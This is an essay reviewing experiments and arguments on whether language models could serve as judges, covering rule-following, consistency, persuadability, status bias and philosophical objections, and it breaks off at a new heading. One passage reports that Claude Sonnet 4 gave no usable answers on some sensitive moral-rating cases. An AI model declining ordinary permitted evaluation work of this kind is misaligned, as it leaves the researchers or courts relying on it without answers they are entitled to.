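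The law had at best a weak influence on the judges' decisions, and the researchers detected no influence from sympathy. According to their summary, which Lutzi (2023) published on a law blog, the judges also somewhat favoured plaintiffs, and those who should have applied the standard tended to follow the older rule instead. In an earlier draft, Klerman and Spamann reported that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

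In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran put this case to GPT-5. It followed the law in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges, which is about what they would have scored by guessing between the two states. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they caution that a judge who applies a standard may be using the latitude it allows. That defence applies only to South Dakota's standard, because Wyoming's rule left no latitude. The judges who applied Wyoming's rule did better, but by a margin small enough to be chance. Another possible explanation for the errors is that federal judges rarely do this sort of work alone. A law clerk would normally research the question and write a memo, so a fair test would compare GPT-5 with a judge who had a clerk and more than 50 minutes. The judges'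 experiment had also been public for years, and GPT-5's training data may have included it. Even so, these caveats do not easily account for GPT-5's two perfect scores. On a question like this one, a court would probably make fewer mistakes with GPT-5 than with an unassisted judge.

### Posner's defence of inconsistent judges

Posner doesn't accept that a perfect score makes a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he observed that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument assumes that experienced judges are better at the job than students. If GPT-4o decides like a student, it probably lacks something that experience gives, such as a sense of when following precedent would be unjust. On this view, some of the judges' departures from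 the law help make them good judges.

Posner's explanation is that the models turn out this way because they learn from the "official story" of law, meaning the reasons that judges publish. The war crimes experiment fits this well. The judges' decisions varied with the defendant, but their written reasons dealt with precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. A model that learned from such opinions would learn to write about precedent, and apparently to decide by it too.

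But the same finding is a problem for Posner. If the judges' sympathy was a form of wisdom, they either hid it or didn't know they were using it, so no higher court could check whether they had used it well. Sympathy also made no difference in the larger accident experiment. That experiment did find a willingness to compensate victims in full. This willingness looks like a view about fairness, but a legislature that caps damages has usually considered that view and rejected it.

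Judges can be better at the whole job without being better at every part of it. Twenty years in court may teach someone to run a hearing or notice an evasive witness, but neither experiment tested those skills. Posner's argument shows that judges can't be measured only by how closely they follow the written law, but not that these judges departed from it for good reasons.

### Law or justice, one at a time

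In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied the tension between legal rules and justice. They ran six experiments with short written cases, covering about 50,000 decisions, and compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and with legal professionals, including judges.

Unlike the people, the models didn't balance law and justice. When told to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in their decisions and reasons, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the rules.

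If the decorator filed a day late after a week in hospital, many people would let the claim through, but they would hesitate if it were a year late. Going by these results, a model told to apply the law would probably reject both claims, and one told to do justice might well accept both.

Katz and Zamir's results suggest that GPT-4o is a formalist when told to apply the law but can drop the rules on request. Claude's summary of *Judge AI* had suggested instead that formalism is deeply embedded in the model's architecture. GPT-4o seems to lack a middle ground between following the rules and dropping them. A court that built such a model into its procedure would have to write the instruction, so it would decide for every litigant at once how strictly to follow the rules, which judges now decide case by case.

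Katz and Zamir made the models somewhat less formalistic by asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, although similar prompts had failed in *Judge AI*. The models were still far more rigid than people. Supplying precedents had little effect, even though precedent had influenced GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes appeal. Perhaps precedent affects a model's decision mainly when no clear written rule settles the answer.

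*AI and the Law*, a page about Katz's research, describes a related experiment on contracts. When the other side faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and its answers presented strict enforcement as both legally correct and morally right.

Models do, however, depart from the textbook on at least one legal standard, reasonable care in negligence. *The Generative Reasonable Person* replaced human participants with models in three published experiments on negligence, consent and the interpretation of contracts. Textbooks often explain reasonable care as weighing the cost of a precaution against its benefit, but the models gave more weight to what other people do. This may be because their training data contains a great deal besides judgments, which may be an advantage for a standard that refers to ordinary people.

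### The same case in different words

Judge Newsom's repeated questions tested whether the models were consistent, meaning that they gave the same answer to the same input. A court also needs stability, meaning that legally irrelevant changes don't alter the answer. A program that always rules for the party whose name comes first in the alphabet is consistent but not stable, because swapping the parties' names would reverse every judgment.

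In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models give stable answers to the kind of question Newsom asked. They took 138 scenarios about the meaning of words in insurance contracts and put each to 15 models in nine wordings. One wording ended with "yes or no?" and another with "no or yes?" Others made the question negative or swapped two options. These slight changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers were also at best moderately correlated with those of 1,338 people who had answered similar questions.

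Fourteen of the 15 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other was GPT-4, released in 2023. The researchers also took the first word of each answer as the decision, so the models could not reason first. Newer models that reason before they answer may well do better.

Newer models seem less sensitive to the order of evidence, but they are still affected by it. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified criminal cases and changed the order of the incriminating and exonerating evidence. The order affected both models' judgments, GPT-5.2's less than GPT-4o's. Asking for a provisional view of guilt before the final decision also affected judgments. Prompts meant to remove these effects didn't do so reliably. Human judges are open to similar influences, so these results are a poor reason to prefer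 judges to machines.

A machine court would also have a remedy that human courts lack, because a human judge can't forget the photographs of peeling paint and consider the café case afresh. The machine court could run the case twice, once with the photographs first and once with the evidence of damp first, and send it to a judge if the results differed.

Consistency can also break down when courts use different models. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* (Rizner and Krzus, Vanderbilt Law School, 2025) tested five models on whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side would be fully compensated. GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys made some more likely to recommend breach and others less likely. Giving advice isn't the same as judging, but two courts that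 bought different systems could differ in the same way, even if each was consistent in its own decisions.

These findings are consistent with GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident case. That case had a fairly clear answer even under South Dakota's standard, because both parties lived in the same state, and changes in wording don't affect the result when the answer is clear. There is no clear answer to what "landscaping" means or to how a case with finely balanced evidence should come out, so small, irrelevant changes can affect the result. The accident experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can follow a rule, but much weaker evidence that it can apply an open standard well.

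### Does the better advocate win?

Legal argument should sometimes change a judge's mind, so it isn't necessarily a fault if a decision changes in response to the arguments. A judge who could never be persuaded would be a bad judge, and so would one who always sided with the more skilful lawyer.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured where 20 model set-ups fall between these extremes. The researchers chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had split, so that competent lawyers could support either side. Four models acting as advocates, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote arguments for both sides. The researchers then drew pairs of opposing arguments at random and had each set-up decide. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each advocate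 would win about half the time.

Persuadability is how far an advocate's share of wins is from that half. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the score is |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*. The score is 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, and 0.5 if one advocate wins every trial.

Every set-up was persuadable to some extent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger won between 63% and just over 90% of the time across set-ups. DeepSeek's chat model was the most easily swayed judge, with the stronger advocate winning about 90% of the time. The stronger advocate's win rate was 66–73% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 68–73% with GPT-5.1 and 73–79% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, depending on the settings.

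A low score isn't always a good sign. GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored lowest with its reasoning set to the minimum. Suttle and Lillis's further tests suggest that some models resist persuasion because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one.

Whether a high score is a fault depends on why the better advocate won. It may have found a point that its opponent missed, which helps the judge, or it may have put the same point more attractively, which doesn't. To separate these explanations, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write a second set of arguments after seeing a summary of those made in the real case. The stronger advocate's lead changed little for most of the judging models, which suggests that presentation explains much of it, though the weaker advocate may have made poor use of the summary.

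The main experiment used only models as judges, so it can't show whether human judges are easier or harder to sway. Whether a human or a machine decides the case, the size of the effect matters to the café owner, who may have no lawyer.

### Prestigious defendants and sympathetic victims

A bias is harder for an opponent to answer than a slick argument, because it may affect the result without anyone mentioning it. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether five models respond to status. In one case, employees accused a company of discrimination, and Liu changed only the company's prestige between versions. Liu aimed for ten valid answers to each version and averaged the awards.

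| Model | Ordinary company | Prestigious company | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5 million | $24.8 million | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9 million | $21.8 million | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9 million | $25.1 million | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5 million | $17.2 million | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3 million | $74.5 million | 3.1 |

Liu compares these ratios with a figure of 3 for people, which makes most of the models look less biased. But the figure for people comes from earlier research on other cases, so people and models never judged the same facts.

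The individual awards also varied widely. Gemini's ran from $20 million to $325 million. The largest must have been against the prestigious company, because the ten awards against the other company averaged $24.3 million and so totaled only $243 million. Without that one award, Gemini's ratio would fall from about 3 to about 1.9. Ten runs are too few to measure a bias when a single run can change the ratio that much.

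Identical prompts gave very different answers here, although Katz and Zamir found much less variation among models than among people. The type of decision may explain the difference, because a model's answers can vary more when it has to set a sum without a tariff to guide it than when it only has to pick a winner.

Liu also tested whether models rate people's moral character higher simply because someone has harmed them. A student whose classmate broke her iPad received a higher rating than the same student with an intact iPad. People raised the rating by about half a point on a nine-point scale. DeepSeek V3.1 matched them, and the other models raised it by more, up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

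The models did better in one respect. People give a lower moral rating to a victim of sexual assault who at first consented and then wanted to stop. The two ChatGPT models did not, but only they gave usable ratings for both versions of the case. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable ratings for either version, or for a case about stealing from patients. Refusing to answer may be sensible for a chatbot, but a court has to decide the cases people bring to it.

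### Writing a judgment that examiners would pass

The experiments so far mainly test decisions about which party should win. A judge must also justify the result in writing, and Moor's test for judicial decisions was the quality of that justification.

An exam in Poland comes close to Moor's test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, on the qualifying exam for members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Human candidates answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. In some versions of the test, the models could use a database of legal texts.

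The models scored satisfactorily on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written judgment. Karp and colleagues report problems including invented material, wrong citations of legal provisions and weak argument. They also had models grade the written work, and those grades often diverged from the official committee's, so a court that uses one model to check another's judgments may get unreliable assessments.

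The exam tested models from 2025 on a specialised area of Polish law, so it may underrate later ones. But models still had trouble citing law correctly in mid-2026. A later version of *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) gives results for six newer models on the Bluebook, the long manual of citation rules that American lawyers use. On basic case citations, Grok 4.5 did best with 57%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 46%. A misplaced comma in a citation rarely changes who wins a case, but the rules are strict and the answers can be checked. The results suggest that GPT-5's perfect record on one legal question won't carry over to every detailed body of rules.

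### What would a correct decision be?

No authority can define the right prison sentence in the way an exam board defines a pass. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), which Oren Gazal of the University of Haifa presented that May, compares GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that models with suitable prompts can sentence more accurately than judges.

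A model can come closer than judges do to the average sentence without being more accurate. Suppose three judges give four, six and eight years. Their average is six, and they miss it by 1.3 years on average. A model that always gives seven years misses it by only one, so it does better by that measure. But if four years was the right sentence, the model is wrong by three years every time, while the judges are wrong by two on average. Closeness to the average mostly reflects predictability, not accuracy. Predictability is still valuable to defendants, who shouldn't get four extra years because of which judge heard the case.

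A two-to-one appeal decision binds the parties, but the extra vote doesn't prove the majority right. Posner and Saran concede that whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge may depend less on progress in AI than on old disputes in legal philosophy.

For such cases, Katz proposes assessing a system on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness together. Using several measures guards against approving a system that does well on only one. A program that gave every offender six years would be perfectly consistent and would never favour the rich, but it would be useless because it would ignore the differences between crimes.

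Disagreement among judges can also be useful. When courts reach different results on similar facts, higher courts and legislators learn that the law is unclear, and each side's reasons help them to fix it. If every court used the same model, its uniform answers could hide that uncertainty. Posner said of a close call, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." But this harms the litigant who loses the toss, and there may be less harmful ways to get the same benefit. A modern system could flag close cases for a higher court, as D'Amato's imaginary computer did, if its scores reliably showed how close a case was. Someone would have to test whether they do.

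Disputed facts, by contrast, have a true answer. A surveyor who opened up the wall could probably find out whether damp made the café's paint peel. Researchers could collect cases in which the truth emerged after the trial, give judges and models the evidence available at trial, and count how often each was right. None of these experiments did that. Most supplied the facts in writing, and so left out the work of establishing them, which D'Amato thought computers were least able to do.

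## What is the case for machine judges?

Most arguments for machine judges start from things that courts often fail to provide, such as a decision within a reasonable time, the same result whoever hears the case, or a way to find out what the law requires before acting. A machine no better than an ordinary judge might still provide these, so supporters don't have to show that it would be wiser than a good judge.

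### More claims than judges can read

Brazil's caseload is extreme, but richer countries have backlogs too. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had more than 75,000 unfinished cases in 2025, according to government figures. In *AI and Civil Justice* (Briggs, 2026), Lord Briggs, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, predicts that the civil courts will be next to face a backlog, as people without lawyers bring a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims.

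Until recently, many claims never reached court because a lawyer could easily charge more than the claim was worth. Now a person can describe a grievance to an LLM and get free legal advice and a document good enough to start a case. The LLM writes the document in seconds, but court staff and judges need far longer just to read it.

Ten years ago the civil courts of England and Wales made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges. The pandemic wiped it out, and Briggs doubts that taxpayers will replace that money while the criminal courts are in a worse state. He also rules out raising court fees to keep people away, citing a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down employment tribunal fees.

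AI summaries and research tools would help judges work faster, but Briggs thinks they can't raise output by nearly enough. Suppose a court receives and decides 100 claims a week. If the number of claims doubles and AI makes the judges 30% faster, the backlog grows by 70 claims a week, or more than 3,600 a year. A machine judge could take on the additional claims at little extra cost.

This argument is strong because, without the machine, there may be no decision at all. A decorator who waits three years for €1,800 may be out of business by then.

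But a faster court doesn't give defendants more time. If filing costs almost nothing and judgment follows within minutes, a debt collector could sue thousands of people in a day. The café owner would still have to notice the claim, find the photographs and answer before the deadline. A machine court could therefore reduce its backlog by shifting the burden to defendants.

The flood of cases would also consist largely of small claims. These often depend on disputed facts, and experiments so far have hardly tested machines on those.

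Briggs does not estimate how many claims will come, and he leaves whether robots should decide them to the public as a "democratic question". England may not be able to answer it quickly. In 2016 Briggs recommended an online court and a committee to prepare its rules, but by May 2026 the committee had still not issued any.

### The judge you happen to get

Human judges can reach very different results in the same case. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) gave 50 American federal judges identical files and asked what sentences they would impose. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

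Asylum decisions show a similar spread in real cases. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian applicants in the same Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The most famous evidence is weaker. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011). Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsher.

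*Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions* (Weinshall-Margel and Shapard, 2011) found that the cases were not heard in random order. The parole boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break and usually left until last the prisoners without lawyers, who lose more often at any hour. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this. Even so, the Danziger study is poor evidence about hunger's effect on rulings, and the case for machine judges doesn't depend on it.

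*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) mentions other irrelevant things that can influence a judge, including a litigant's looks and height, friendship with a lawyer, donations to the judge's election campaign, and hopes of promotion. A machine has no friends and no career, and one system could apply the same approach to every asylum seeker in Miami. GPT-5's perfect score in Posner and Saran's experiment suggests that this is realistic where the law is clear.

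A consistent system can still be unfair if it makes the same unfair decision every time. Mystal (2026), in *What Happens When "Your Honor" Is a Robot?*, points to COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American criminal courts use. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 77% more likely than white defendants to get a higher risk score, after its analysis controlled for prior crimes, later reoffending, age and gender. The company that makes COMPAS replied that the program was wrong about 40% of the time for both groups. Both statements can be true, because the program can be wrong equally often about each group while overestimating the risk for one and underestimating it for the other.

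There are options besides biased judges and biased machines, although Mystal, who is scathing about how American courts treat Black people, calls the decision between them "a choice between evils". American federal courts adopted sentencing guidelines in 1987, partly because of disparities like those in the extortion case. Courts can also have judges sit in panels, or show them how far their own record differs from their colleagues'. A gap between 5% and 88% proves that judges should be constrained, but anyone who wants to replace them must also show that these milder remedies fail.

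### A country with one judge

In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines removing judges altogether. Kieffaber aims the argument at textualists, who hold that judges should follow only the words of a statute, regardless of what its authors intended or how bad the result is.

The thought experiment is set in 2030, when AI reads statutes far better than a typical federal judge does. A new democratic republic elects human legislators to write its laws and builds a single LLM, Judge.AI, to apply them to the facts of every case.

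Citizens can also ask Judge.AI in advance whether a planned action is legal, and it answers with reasons. The answer is binding, so if the citizen does exactly what they described and ends up in court, Judge.AI will give the same ruling. For example, a decorator could ask before starting work whether painting a particular wall would breach the contract.

Precedents would disappear, along with most lawyers, because the machine would apply the statute directly each time. Anyone who disliked an answer would have to ask the legislature to change the law. Kieffaber expects legislators to amend laws much more often, since judges would no longer quietly fix flaws in them.

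Kieffaber asks readers to assume that all this works, and then argues that a textualist must welcome it, because textualism's only real aim is predictability and no other system could be as predictable as Judge.AI. Kieffaber never claims that Judge.AI would be good, so a reader who finds it horrifying can take the article as an argument against textualism.

#### Is predictability all that textualists want?

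Many textualists would say they follow the words of a statute because elected legislators voted for them. Kieffaber answers that a majority can vote for anything, including atrocities, so goodness can't be the aim of democracy, which leaves predictability. This doesn't follow, because a person can value elections as a fair way to settle disagreements without believing that they always produce good laws.

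Kieffaber argues that where a statute has no definite meaning, Judge.AI could flip a coin, as long as it announced the result beforehand and kept to it. Kieffaber adds that Judge.AI could decide every case this way and still serve the public will better than today's courts do.

If Judge.AI interpreted statutes by flipping a coin, it might announce a two-year time limit for claims when the legislature had set six. Everyone would know the limit, but no textualist would accept the ruling, because the machine ignored what the legislature enacted. Amending the statute wouldn't help, since the machine could ignore the new words too. Textualists must therefore care not only about predictability but also about whether the legislature's words decide the case.

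#### Can general words settle every case in advance?

A well-known example in legal philosophy is a rule against vehicles in a park, which clearly bans cars but may or may not ban bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Kieffaber calls the rule terribly written and says the same of "the freedom of speech" and "cruel and unusual punishment". Judge.AI would enforce such laws as written until the legislature was embarrassed into fixing them.

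More careful drafting would help, but a list of banned vehicles written in 1990 would not include electric scooters. Judge.AI could still decide whether scooters are banned, and everyone could know the answer before riding one. But the answer would come from the machine, because it isn't in the legislature's words. Textualists object when judges make law this way, and Judge.AI might do it thousands of times a day.

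Advance rulings also depend on the description the citizen types in. Suppose the decorator asks about painting a "slightly damp" wall, and Judge.AI approves. After the paint peels, the café owner insists that the wall was soaking. The ruling can't settle their dispute until somebody finds out how wet the wall was.

Kieffaber doubts that Judge.AI could reliably tell whether a witness is lying, and accepts that trials might survive to settle disputes of fact, with a jury giving its findings to the machine. The article's eventual solution is for people to live inside a computer simulation that records everything they do. Without that, disputes of fact would remain about as unpredictable as they are now. Judge.AI would give the most certainty to people whose plans are easy to describe and leave evidence behind, such as a company drafting a contract.

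### Judging a machine by its opinions

Volokh, a law professor, sets a lower standard than Kieffaber's perfect machine. He argues that an AI system should be allowed to judge if its written opinions are at least as good as those of the average judge it would replace, however it produces them.

To test whether a machine can judge as well as a human, Volokh proposes a contest named after John Henry, the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill. The machine and, say, ten average judges decide the same ten cases. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, evaluates the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the average human.

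The panel judges each opinion by whether it persuades them that the result is right. Volokh prefers this to asking which opinion is correct, since experts disagree about what correctness means. This test also works for decisions based on rules, standards or discretion, because an opinion that misreads a rule or imposes an unreasonable sentence won't persuade experienced judges.

The machine can use the same idea to decide a case. It writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then issues the one it predicts the panel would find most persuasive. In the café case, it would choose among opinions ordering full payment, part payment and no payment.

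Volokh would introduce such a machine gradually. It would begin by drafting opinions for judges, and if the judges almost never needed to change its drafts, it would get the power to decide cases. Law firms promote junior lawyers in much the same way. The machine's skill at finding facts would need a separate test, using recorded testimony from cases in which the truth is known.

The proposal's weakness is that the result easiest to defend may not be the right one. When Suttle and Lillis had models judge cases, much of the stronger advocate's advantage seemed to come from presentation. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist such tricks after decades of practice, and asks how anyone could call a judge bad while finding its opinions consistently correct. But an opinion may be convincing because it leaves out awkward evidence, such as a photograph, and a panel that reads only the opinions can't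 notice the omission. The panel would have to study the whole case file, which is slow but perhaps practical for a test that certifies a machine for thousands of cases.

Volokh's test also fits badly with the argument from inconsistency. If sympathy sways judges, opinions that appeal to their sympathies will probably persuade them, so the contest could certify a machine that shares their biases. Volokh concedes that the panel will have biases and replies that fallible people have to choose judges somehow. That is a fair defence of the test, but it should disappoint people who want machine judges in order to avoid human prejudice.

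### Unikowsky's trials with Claude

Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues cases before the US Supreme Court, informally tested Claude 3 Opus as a judge. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) reproduces part of his account from that June. He gave Claude the lawyers' written arguments in all 37 cases that the Court had decided on the merits so far that term. Claude reached the Court's result in 27, and in the other ten he often found its analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He concluded that Claude could already serve as a Supreme Court justice.

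The score is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court overturns roughly 70% of the decisions it reviews. A program that always answered "reverse" would have got close to 27 out of 37. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) reports that the best players in an online Supreme Court prediction league reached 85%, though they were predicting what the justices would do, while Claude was deciding the cases itself.

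Unikowsky's own reaction is closer to what Volokh had in mind, but he was the only evaluator and knew which analysis was Claude's. Claude also had excellent material, much more than a café owner's angry letter would give it, because specialist lawyers had written the arguments and lower courts had already dealt with most of the facts.

In July 2025 Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions the justices had asked him at a real hearing, and said that a robot lawyer would be an above-average advocate. Ho and Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, call the result striking but note that Claude sometimes missed the point of a question. Justice Elena Kagan has praised Claude's analysis of a dispute on which she had written opinions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kagan Says She Was Impressed by AI Bot Claude's Legal Analysis*. In 2026 Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky in court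 whether the justices should let Claude decide the case.

Models have improved a lot since 2024, and a newer one might agree with the Court more often or write better opinions. A convincing test would still need evaluators who don't know which opinions a machine wrote, and case files as messy as those ordinary courts receive.

### The same mistake in every case

Even a fair contest like Volokh's would compare only average quality, and the people who run a court system also need to know who suffers from the mistakes.

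Suppose 1,000 judges each get 5% of their cases wrong, and a machine gets 2% wrong. Over 100,000 cases, the judges would make 5,000 mistakes and the machine would make 2,000. The judges' mistakes would be scattered, but the machine's could all fall on people who answered a claim by letter instead of using the form, so that every one of them would lose in every court in the country.

Appeals would do little for people who wrongly lose before a perfectly consistent machine, because it will give the same wrong answer every time it looks at the same file. With human judges, if each errs 5% of the time, independently of the other, someone who wrongly lost has a 95% chance of winning on appeal. The real chance is lower, because judges share the same training and can be misled by the same evidence.

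Kieffaber explains that no country relies on a single human judge because that judge would have too many cases, nobody would check the mistakes, and any bias would affect everyone. Judge.AI solves the workload problem, but it avoids the other two only because the thought experiment assumes that it is neutral and accurate. Kieffaber wants people to screen its rulings for glitches, but any error not caused by a software fault would stand as law. If the machine misread a statute for any other reason, its misreading would bind the whole country until the legislature acted.

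People could also exploit an error once they found it, and advance rulings would help them find one. Kieffaber imagines a company that submits thousands of shady schemes until one is ruled legal. He hopes that public-spirited people would search for loopholes too and get the legislature to close them, but admits that victims would suffer in the meantime. Volokh would accept machine judges only if they were protected against hacking. Mystal worries that the owners of these systems can adjust them in secret. If every court used the same system, one unannounced update could change the outcome of cases nationwide overnight.

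Defenders of machine judges can fairly reply that a repeated mistake is easier to correct than the judges' 5,000 scattered mistakes, which nobody could track down. Once somebody discovers that the machine ignores letters, engineers can fix it everywhere and rerun every affected case.

Discovering the mistake is the difficult part. When two judges disagree about letters, the losing side can point to the other ruling and ask a higher court which is right. A single machine produces no conflicting rulings. A court could run several different models on each case and send disagreements to a person. This would catch some errors, but not those the models share because they learned from similar texts. If each court chose its own model, conflicting rulings would return, but so would the kind of lottery seen in the Miami asylum court.

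## Does a fair judgment need a human mind?

Some philosophers and lawyers hold that a machine shouldn't judge even if engineers fixed these faults and nobody could tell its judgments apart from a good judge's. Their objections don't depend on the machine making mistakes, so better test scores wouldn't resolve them. Weizenbaum took this position in 1976, and later writers have tried to state it more precisely.

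### The right result for the right reason

Afrouzi imagines two judges. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle in the universe and so can predict exactly which ink marks a human judge's printer would produce. The other, a "syntax monster", predicts them just as perfectly from patterns in existing texts. People give them the judge's job, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings.

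When Tom asks why he must pay, the Martian can only talk about particles, and the monster can only say which words tend to appear together. Neither answer is an attempt to justify the order, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying. A human judge might answer that Tom borrowed the money and that the law makes borrowers repay. That may be a bad justification, but it is at least an attempt at one. An economist's forecast doesn't have this problem, because nobody expects it to rest on anything except causes and correlations.

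The argument depends on the premises that a judgment must rest on a reason that could justify it and that every AI system, however advanced, works by correlation. For Afrouzi, an AI system "decides" a case only metaphorically. The system predicts which result people would regard as correct, and better data only improves the prediction.

Volokh would accept a machine's written reasons if they were persuasive enough. Afrouzi replies that people can look for a justification after any decision, even one based on the position of the planets. He adds that in many hard cases, no answer is right in advance. The court's result is right partly because the court reached it by weighing reasons, and this isn't true of a result from a machine that never weighed any.

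The Martian example is less damaging than it seems, because legal reasons still control the result indirectly. The Martian predicts what a judge would decide, and the judge would decide for legal reasons. If the legislature changed the law on loans, the judge's ruling would change, and so would the Martian's.

The premise about correlation is also doubtful. A chess program that learns by playing against itself doesn't predict which move a person would make. GPT-5 applied the correct law every time in Posner and Saran's experiment. Afrouzi accepts that mechanical rule-following is good enough for a human judge, so the dispute is about whether GPT-5 followed the law or only imitated people who follow it. Its statistical workings don't settle this, because a judge's brain works by electrical and chemical signals and judges still have reasons.

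Afrouzi anticipates this comparison and answers that brain signals correspond to the current in a computer's circuits, while the statistics correspond to the thinking itself. That may be true of a simple prediction program. But some models work through a statute step by step before they answer, and it is unclear why the statistics rather than the steps should count as their thinking.

Human judges may not always meet Afrouzi's standard either. Judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned the sympathy that seemed to sway them. Afrouzi deliberately sets the standard low, so that a decision passes if any legal or moral reason played a part in it. He accepts that even a tyrant's whim would pass, so the standard gives Tom very little protection.

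Juries are harder for Afrouzi to explain, because they give no reasons and their members may agree on a verdict for different reasons. He suggests that each juror's vote has a reason even if the verdict as a whole does not, but he isn't sure this works. If it fails, he would limit the argument to trials without juries, which would exclude many of the most serious criminal cases.

Afrouzi says the argument applies to all AI, past, present and future. That is true only if no AI system can ever decide cases for legal reasons, which is a claim about technology. According to Afrouzi, the philosopher John Tasioulas is more cautious and limits his criticism of machine adjudication to deep learning, the method behind LLMs.

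### A judge who could stand in the dock

Another objection applies however the machine thinks. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue for "role-reversibility", the principle that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be subject to such decisions themselves. A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant next year. Role-reversibility gives the juror a sense of "there but for the grace of God", and it makes the verdict a form of self-rule. A machine can't go to prison, so Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would accept robot judges only when there are robot defendants.

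In practice, many human judges can't be subject to the kinds of decisions they make. An immigration judge who is a citizen won't face deportation, and a judge of 60 will never be tried in a youth court. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require only "a meaningful sense" in which the roles could be reversed. They could say that the immigration judge might have been born elsewhere, but role-reversibility then depends largely on imagination.

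*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) also rejects this argument, although it opposes machine judges. It accepts that human judges must be open to role reversal, but says that role reversal serves further ends, which a machine court might achieve in other ways. One such end is presumably restraint, since people have a reason not to make a power cruel if they may have to face it themselves. In a machine court, that power would belong to the people who write the laws and set the machine's instructions, and they could be as subject to its judgments as everyone else.

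This reply is good if role-reversibility is only a safeguard, but it fails if being judged by one's equals matters in itself, as the talk of self-rule suggests. Better technology would not make a machine an equal in that sense unless the machine could also be punished.

### Being heard by someone who understands

Litigants want the judge to listen to them as well as to reach the right result. In *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) bases this claim on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this account, the state's use of force to carry out a decision counts as law rather than mere power only if the parties have given their reasons and the decision-maker has answered with a justification that even the loser could regard as reasonable. Meliniotis thinks a machine can produce text that looks like such an answer but can't take part in the exchange.

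A judge who signs the order before the café owner speaks, and then doesn't listen, wrongs the owner even if the order is correct. A hearing therefore matters for more than its effect on the result. The wrong seems to be that nothing the owner said could have made a difference. A good machine would avoid this wrong, because it would take every sentence into account and would have ruled differently on different evidence.

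The machine may still not understand what it is like to watch a business fail. Nobody knows whether a machine ever could, and experiments with court cases won't settle the question. But most judges have never lost a business either, and the owner can't tell from a judge's nod whether the judge understands.

Meliniotis also cites the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people accept defeat more readily when they believe the decision-maker listened. The finding is about people's beliefs, which may change as they get used to machines, so it can't show that a hearing before a machine is defective.

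### Mercy and equity

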